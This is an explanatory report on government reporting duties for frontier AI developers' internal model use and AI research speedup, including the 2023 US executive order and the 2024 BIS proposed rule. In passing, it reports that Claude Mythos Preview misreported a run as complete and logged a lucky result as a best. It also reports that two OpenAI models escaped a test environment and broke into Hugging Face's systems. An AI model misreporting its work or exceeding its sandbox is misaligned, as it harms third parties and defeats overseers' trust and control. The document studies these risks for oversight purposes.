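# Reporting AI Companies' Internal AI Use and Research Speedup to Governments

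## What happens inside AI companies before the public sees a model

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law defines the term differently. They use their models internally before offering them to customers, and a growing share of that use is work on the next model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted or debated rules that would require these companies to report what they run internally, how capable it is, how much of their research AI performs, and how much AI speeds that research up. The rules apply at different points in a model's life, so the order of events matters.

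### From training to release

Developers first gather and clean text, images and code. They then pre-train the model, which processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat interface, filters or tools for running code, and deploy the result, either inside the company or to outside customers. The stages overlap, and most of them include testing.

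Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions or do tasks, such as writing an itinerary for a chatbot user.

The AI developer Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving staff access to an early version on 24 February. During training, Anthropic tested saved versions of the model, including one without safeguards so that testers could see its raw abilities. Early signs suggested that the model would be very strong. According to the system card, the technical document that accompanied the announcement, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, its first such review, to check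 that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Testing showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

The two dates are 42 days apart, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as available internally for "at least six weeks" before its announcement. During that time, Anthropic also gave it to external testers, including government organisations, and a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the launch partners had it well before 7 April. Anthropic was already using the model for ordinary work. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research and development,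 model training and security among the uses, with frequent human involvement in some settings but not in others.

Other models have had longer or shorter internal periods. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) puts the period at six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and finds signs of internal use before release for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Delaney and colleagues think the period has generally shortened since GPT-4, but its exact length is often unknown. For GPT-5, the only firm figure is that one outside tester had access for three weeks. The trend could reverse, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors. Some models may never be released.

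AI companies' use of their own models is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Under that definition, a model no longer counts once customers get it, even if the company's researchers go on using it exactly as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the limit for this reason. A wider definition suits a reporting duty better, one that covers the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can also use it. For example, an Anthropic engineer's use of a Claude model to write training code counts both before and after that model's release. The internal version may also differ from the one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*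 (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies can run models internally with fewer safeguards and with permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch training runs.

### How AI takes part in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI research loop into four steps: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which lead to new ideas.

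As of mid-2026, people still did most of the first step. Models can propose and rank hypotheses. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a trial in which a group of Claude agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment for an open problem in AI safety. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

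Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code, and collecting or generating data to train or test on. AI already does a lot of this work. Coding agents write and edit entire files, models produce synthetic training data, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. A large training run is harder, since researchers have to spread the work across many machines and watch for failures. Chan and colleagues found limited data on how well AI helps with this. In one case at Anthropic, training jobs started to fail by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the failures to a single debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take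 two to three days.

In the last step, models draw charts and look for patterns across runs, and their mistakes can mislead people who rely on their analysis. Mythos Preview once reported that a training run was complete because it mistook the target for the progress made. After another task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Users and reviewers at Anthropic caught both errors.

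AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do any part of this loop, such as when a researcher has a model code an experiment and only checks the result. Recursive self-improvement is the most extreme form, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human direction. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

Research speedup is how many times faster AI research advances than it would without AI help. A company that makes a year's normal progress in six months because of AI has a speedup of two. Speeding up one step speeds up the whole project by less. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent of its old time, so the speedup is about 1.8. Faster coding also does not supply the chips that experiments need. Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own productivity gain from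 Mythos Preview at about fourfold, while the company estimated the effect on overall progress at less than twofold.

Even a worker's own reported gain from AI depends on whether a survey asks about time saved or value produced. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, because this can differ from the time saved once people change which tasks they take on. A dashboard that AI builds in minutes instead of days counts as a large time saving but may add little to the research.

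### Why ordinary data reveal internal use late

When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all start to report on it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out. Sales figures do not capture it because nobody buys the work a model does for its own developer. Independent testers can score only models they can access, so public benchmark results for an internal model usually have to wait until its release. Anthropic also concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Economic statistics can record a developer's revenue, payroll and chip purchases, but they do not separate chips that serve customers from chips that run experiments, and they are published well after the period they describe. Faster research would eventually lead to better products, but by then the model behind it could have been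 in use for months.

### Four things a government could ask for

A government that wants to know sooner has to ask, and the answer depends heavily on what it asks for. The replies in the table below are invented, but a developer could truthfully give replies like these without disclosing anything more.

| Information | A possible reply | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of internal models | "Our best internal model solves 90 per cent of a set of hard research-coding tasks." | Whether ten people use the model or the whole company does, and for what |
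| List of systems in internal use | "We run these five models, two of them unreleased, since these dates." | What each model can do, and how much work it does |
| Share of work done by AI | "AI writes 80 per cent of our code." | Which models write it, and whether research goes any faster |
| Estimated research speedup | "Our research advances 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI." | Which systems cause the gain, and what else they can do |

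Real disclosures have the same gaps. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. The figure covers only one kind of work, and it does not identify the models or measure any change in the pace of research. It also does not show how closely people supervise the work. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long models operate without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

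Models can also improve faster without AI having sped up the research. Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index and found that its models had improved faster in the period before Mythos Preview than they had earlier, but it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant AI help. A government with only the scores would have seen the acceleration but could not have determined its cause. Anthropic based the attribution on interviews with the staff involved. It described these as its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because details of the advance were sensitive, and it gave external reviewers more information.

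### Three audiences

Any reporting rule must also settle who sees the information. Whatever a company tells the public also reaches its competitors and anyone who hopes to misuse the model. A government body can instead receive a confidential filing, which officials may read but must protect from public release. An outside auditor can go further than either by examining the company's records and the models themselves, usually under an agreement that limits what the auditor may publish.

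Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and keep the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. One of their worries is that if a company announced that it had moved a large share of its chips to internal use, rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research. Some facts lose their sensitivity quickly, so a developer could tell regulators at once how an unreleased model relates to its public ones and tell everyone else after a short delay. Delaney and colleagues consider reporting on misbehaviour by AI systems more suitable for a public summary, but would put the company's defences against its own employees in a confidential annex, since a published description could guide a malicious insider.

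When a company withholds a passage from a report, the public cannot tell whether it had good reason. Anthropic tried to partly address this problem with its risk update on Mythos Preview. It redacted text that it considered dangerous or commercially sensitive, promised the full version to some external reviewers, and said it would ask them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the fullest example so far of the auditor's role. Four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each let METR use its strongest internal models and read their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which facts it could disclose. The assessment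 window closed on 16 March, three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an auditor can examine internal systems well before the public sees them. But participation was voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that the need to keep good relations with the companies had shaped the exercise.

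## Why people who expect fast and slow AI progress both ask for disclosure

METR could examine the four companies' internal models only because the companies agreed. Since 2024, researchers and policy analysts have published several proposals for more regular disclosure. Some of the people behind these proposals disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance.

### The main proposals of 2024 and 2025

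In late September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI. Two people who had disagreed about the bill then wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which TIME magazine published on 15 October. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other was Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research centre. They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

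- A company tells the public when it first observes that a model in development has a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It does not have to explain how it achieved this, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety case, a reasoned argument that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It may redact sensitive passages.
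- Whistleblower protections cover employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about SB 1047, but they agreed that nobody knew how far AI would advance within a decade, that the leading companies rarely published their most advanced research, and that the public could not debate systems it did not know about. Their article is weak evidence that people with opposite forecasts want the same thing, because both said they were deeply uncertain about the future. By February 2026 Ball expected rapid automation, and in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* he predicted that AI would soon expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

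None of the four measures covers how much research AI does. In March 2025, METR addressed that question in its *Response to Request for Information*, submitted after the US government asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. METR recommended measuring R&D automation inside the leading developers and suggested one indicator, the ratio of computing to labour in a company's research spending. The ratio rises if a company runs AI agents where it would once have hired engineers, but it also rises when the company buys more chips for larger experiments, so the ratio alone cannot establish that AI has replaced human work. METR also suggested adding questions about automation to existing federal business surveys.

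A month later, Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, focused on when companies should disclose and to whom. They worried that an AI system with hidden goals could work on its own successors and gain resources without anyone noticing, or that a company could gain enough power from an internal acceleration to threaten democratic institutions. They recommended that companies write a system card before using a model internally, and share details of its capabilities, test results and safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggested that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in return.

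In November 2025, five forecasters with opposing views on the pace of AI progress published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had written "AI as Normal Technology", also published that month, which argues that AI's transformative effects will take decades.

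Three of the points concern disclosure. The five agreed that the law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training. They wanted governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, so information about capability trends, safety techniques, incidents and test results should reach the public quickly. They did not specifically ask for figures on AI's share of research or on research speedup.

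The two sides still disagreed about most of what would make such information urgent. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

| Question | Authors of "AI 2027" | Authors of "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Capabilities probably grow explosively | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
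| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon, and only through long contact with the real world |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | They are a poor guide to whether AI can do the real job |
| What would keep very advanced AI safe? | Solving alignment, because other controls would fail against superhuman systems | Alignment helps, but so do other means of control |

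### Two arguments for the same information

People who expect fast change argue roughly as follows:

1. AI may soon take over AI research, and better AI would then produce still better AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years.
2. Companies use their best models internally first, so the acceleration could begin with no outward sign.
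3. Once it began, governments would have less time than they normally need to make policy.
4. Governments therefore need information from inside the companies before it begins.

Those who expect slow change can reach a similar conclusion from other premises:

1. Obstacles outside the laboratory, such as slow adoption, will probably keep AI's effects gradual.
2. This forecast could be wrong, and it is better to test it against evidence than to make policy on speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.
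3. Knowing what AI systems can do and how they fail is useful even if no acceleration comes.
4. Governments should therefore seek the information now, without first deciding which forecast is right.

The second argument needs fewer assumptions about the future, but it justifies a less demanding duty. If AI changes society over decades, annual reports are probably frequent enough. But if research could become ten times faster, each annual report would cover a decade of research at today's pace, and officials would need to hear about major changes within weeks or days. A government that adopts only what both camps can defend might get reports too late to address the danger that worries the first camp most.

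### Whether new data would settle the dispute

The joint article grew out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. CSET published their findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The participants broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it, though they disagreed widely about how likely it was. They also agreed that better data would be valuable, since outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

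However, Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to contradict it. Suppose a company truthfully reports that AI now does 80 per cent of its research work. Someone who expects slow progress could argue that AI took over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the rest will take much longer to automate and will limit the speedup. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that research is now moving faster, so the rest will soon be automated too. The figure is also compatible with a third possibility, that people will keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

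Early warning is also difficult because clear evidence of full automation might appear only shortly before it happens. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks in levels, from software and hardware engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, which full automation requires. They suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. They rated two possible signs from inside companies as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions of which work still needs a human.

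A paper from September 2026 identifies a quantity that could narrow the dispute. The authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their analysis uses the "returns to research effort", written *r*, which weighs the growth of an AI research workforce against the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. After full automation:

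- if *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades;
- if *r* equals 1, it continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates are substantially uncertain because they rest on limited data and simplified models.

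To improve them, researchers need to know how companies divide their R&D spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research work. Only the companies have these numbers. METR suggested the same ratio in 2025, but with all computing in one category, and splitting it removes the ratio's main ambiguity. But much of the disagreement is about whether AI can take over the hardest research tasks, which even a precise value of *r* would not show.

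### What governments would do with the reports

The two camps agree much less about how a government should respond to what it learns. In their joint article, Kapoor and colleagues mention testing models, coordinating defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves, and reacting appropriately to new developments. They also agree on one firm restriction, which is that current AI systems should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They do not say what a government should do if a report shows that research has suddenly become five times faster.

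At the CSET workshop, even supporters of more transparency disagreed about whether it should be mandatory and what the public should see. Some participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues point out that a strict legal duty could make companies more guarded, for instance by giving their lawyers more say over disclosures. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. The workshop produced no strong recommendations, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a quarterly filing.

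Some who expect fast change have been more specific. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen contributed to "AI 2040", a 2026 plan built around a verified agreement between the United States and China. Its disclosure supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, considers who should have real-time access to data centres and who should know about experiments and training runs in progress. Officials would use this access to check that each side kept its promises. The joint article does not commit Narayanan and Kapoor to such a scheme, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

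Many employees of the AI companies also want governments to prepare for more than reporting. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities growing faster than people can understand or control. They added that society might need the option to take more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

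The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. According to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 of the total were anonymous. By 2 August the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Still, the signatories were a self-selected minority. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that they made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The list is good evidence that many people with inside knowledge take a rapid acceleration seriously, but not of what most of their colleagues think.

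A security breach that OpenAI had recently disclosed added to the concern. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a reporting duty that began only at a model's release would not have covered it.

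Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the statement, proposed in a separate comment to start with more domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because democratic decisions depend on that information. The next step would be to build the means for international coordination. The statement itself does not include a request for reports on internal use.

Chan, Winter and colleagues propose a similar sequence. Visibility is their first priority, and they ask policymakers to consider standardised reports to governments and outside auditors on:

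- what might limit an acceleration, such as computing power or tasks that AI cannot do;
- how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving;
- how companies decide to widen internal use, how they supervise the systems, and what incidents have occurred.

They also suggest measures beyond reports, such as independent tests before internal deployment or auditors stationed inside companies. Their second priority is to prepare ways to steer and constrain an acceleration. Governments could set safety conditions for continued development, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research work.

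### Whether disclosure leads to restriction

Opponents of regulation can object that disclosure is a first step to restriction. A reporting law has to define the companies and models it covers, assign an office to receive reports, and penalise companies that do not file. A later law could use the same definitions and office to stop a training run, and an alarming report would create pressure to pass such a law. Some critics of "Pacing the Frontier" objected even to preparing for an agreement, which they called "international tyranny", according to Mowshowitz.

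Several supporters of disclosure do hope for further steps. METR's 2025 comment recommended that the government prepare for external oversight and stricter security requirements as well as reporting. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that full transparency would make rules for AI alignment much easier to work out and enforce. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, from the lead sponsors of three state laws, called on the companies to pace development together. Ball's position has changed too. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo specified that safety cases should not need a regulator's approval. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argued for frontier AI statutes that cover large developers as companies. A year later Ball, by then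 at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that it would be negligent not to plan for a slowdown. These examples do not show that disclosure caused anyone to favour restriction, since AI had also become much more capable in the meantime.

One reply is that ignorance can produce worse laws. Kokotajlo and Ball warned that a misinformed public could pass harmful rules, or fail to act when needed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that policymakers who receive safety reports can design more targeted regulation. Reports could also weaken the case for restriction, for example if they showed AI's share of research rising while the pace of progress stayed the same. This reply will not persuade someone who expects officials to act on every alarming figure and ignore the reassuring ones.

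Lawmakers can also require companies to file reports without giving the agency authority to block a model, much as Kokotajlo and Ball proposed for safety cases. A later legislature could add that authority, but it would have to pass a new law and defend it in public.

Events in 2026 suggest that governments can restrict AI without first having a reporting system. Nolan describes how the Trump administration spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Without a reporting duty, outsiders had less information to judge whether the restrictions were justified.

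Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare powers to slow AI development, but they caution that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Detailed reports on each company's progress would make such abuse easier, which is a reason to limit by law who may read them and for what purpose.

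## The US federal reporting duty of 2023 and its end in 2025

The United States has already tried mandatory, confidential reporting by AI companies. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models during development, before any release. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had sent out a survey and proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the regulation.

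### Who had to report, and on what

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. Such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally without human labels;
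- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Speeding up AI research was not among them. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using the dangerous abilities.

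These companies had to give the government information on three subjects, and keep it up to date:

- **Training.** Any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, and the physical and digital security of the training process.
- **Model weights.** Who owns and holds the weights (another name for the parameters), and how the company protects them from theft.
- **Safety tests.** The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately search for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them.

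The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The second duty applied to any company, organisation or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a group of machines linked so that they can train a model together. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they built no models.

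The order set temporary thresholds and told Commerce to replace them as needed. The last column shows what Commerce proposed in September 2024.

| What triggers a report | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
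| Computing cluster | Machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | Links of over 300 gigabits per second, a maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, and no mention of a single data centre |

The model thresholds measure total operations, while the cluster threshold measures operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A group of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 116 days. Its owner could therefore have a reportable model without a reportable cluster.

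Neither duty depended on a sale or a public release, so a developer had to report a large enough model even if only its own researchers would ever use it. But the list of subjects to report covered how a company built, guarded and tested a model, and did not mention what its staff used it for.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from Congress to make private companies file reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct parts of American industry to support national defence. Section 705 allows the president to require reports "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, including information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that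 also administers export controls.

BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) why AI developers fell under the act. Its argument had four steps:

1. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and more powerful models could make their products much better.
2. The government must make sure that these suppliers can get such models, so it needs to know who is building them and who has the hardware to do so.
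3. Suppliers cannot depend on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an attacker can disable, so the government also needs test results and security details.
4. Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use the same kind of model to develop weapons, so the government needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found.

The second step describes an ordinary industrial survey of the kind BIS had long conducted in other sectors. The fourth is further from the act's usual purpose because it concerns preparing for dangers from the models as well as buying them.

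Republicans in Congress objected almost at once. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the act for wartime munitions supply, and that the AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that AI, semiconductors, data centres and drones now matter to defence, along with tanks and missiles. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the duty, published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The group added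 that the act exists to remedy shortages of defence goods, while the reporting duty neither responded to a shortage nor increased production.

Defenders of the administration pointed to how the act's scope had widened over time. At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Joyce Beatty said that Congress had extended the meaning of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security, according to *House Committee on Financial Services* (2024), a summary by the financial trade association SIFMA.

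Obernolte's point about wartime is weak because the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and does not require a declared war. The foundation's objection is harder to answer. Section 705 clearly permits studies of industry, but a permanent duty to hand over safety test results looks more like regulating a product than studying supply.

Commerce's powers under the act were also due to end on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, according to July 2024 Senate testimony by Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who ran the BIS division responsible for the surveys. The duty would therefore soon have needed a vote in Congress even under a president who supported it. Kendler's testimony appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026).

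### The survey of January 2024

Raimondo said at a Stanford University event in January 2024 that the administration was about to use the act to question AI companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS issued the survey on 26 January, two days before the order's deadline. It was mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Kendler told the House in May that the survey was meant to show how developers were building frontier models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure.

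At least some companies answered the survey. The Federal Register notice of September 2024 states that BIS "collected information" through it and explains what companies that had already submitted complete answers would have to do next. Another law firm's memo, Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), notes that the White House said in January that reporting had begun, apparently a reference to the survey.

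The notice does not name the companies, count them or summarise their answers. It estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, but a company could also have received the survey because of its plans, so the estimate is not a count of replies. Section 705 forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore know that reports arrived, but they cannot judge whether the reports were complete or whether officials learned anything from them that the companies had not already made public.

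### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 9 September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the single survey into a regular duty. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The process had four steps:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months.
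2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS needed an answer clarified, the company would have seven days.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter, for seven quarters, before it could stop.

Under the six-month outlook, a company that decided in March to start a training run in September would have told BIS by 15 April, about five months ahead. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, after the run had started, because the rule did not require companies to report significant changes soon after they happened.

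Starting to use a model internally would not have triggered a report either. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. If the rule had been in force and the model had exceeded the threshold, BIS might have known about the training run by 15 January. But the first filing date after internal use began was 15 April, eight days after the public announcement. Officials would have learned of the internal use earlier only if they had asked about it in follow-up questions.

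BIS invited comments until 11 October on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The objection applies to many AI laws, since the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

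Storing the filings was also a practical worry, because a thief who obtained a complete set would have learned where the country's largest AI clusters were and how each company guarded its models. In the July hearing, Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS's budget had stayed at $191 million for two years, that its main licensing and enforcement systems dated from 2006 and 2008, and that it needed money for more secure computers and for technical experts. Kolt and colleagues had argued in April that a government body needs strong information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence to make good use of such reports. By Kendler's account, BIS still needed to improve at least its information security and technical competence.

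### What the questions would have revealed

The proposed rule listed the topics that BIS's questions had to cover and allowed BIS to add others. The table compares each topic, and the two kinds of initial notice, with the information a government would need about AI's role in research.

| Information required | Internal use | Share of research done by AI | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | No, only that a model exists or soon will | No | No |
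| Notice of a large cluster | No, only total computing power | No | No |
| Training and development activities, and their security | In part, if the company used one model to help build another and described this | Only if BIS asked | No |
| Ownership, possession and security of the weights | In part, through details of who can reach them | No | No |
| Red-team results and the company's response | No, only what the model can do | No | No |
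| Other information on safety, reliability or national security | Only if BIS asked | Only if BIS asked | Only if BIS asked |

Suppose a developer had reported a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, given the location of its cluster, described the physical and digital security protecting the model's weights, and disclosed that the model was very good at finding software flaws. Officials would have known about a powerful model months before the public, but not how widely the company used it or whether the model was writing the training code for its successor.

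BIS could have asked how much of the training code an AI system had written, because the phrase "activities related to training" is broad enough to cover that question. It could also have asked about research speedup under the final topic, if it considered faster AI progress a national security concern. But the rule did not require BIS to ask either question, and a company that answered only the listed topics would have complied in full.

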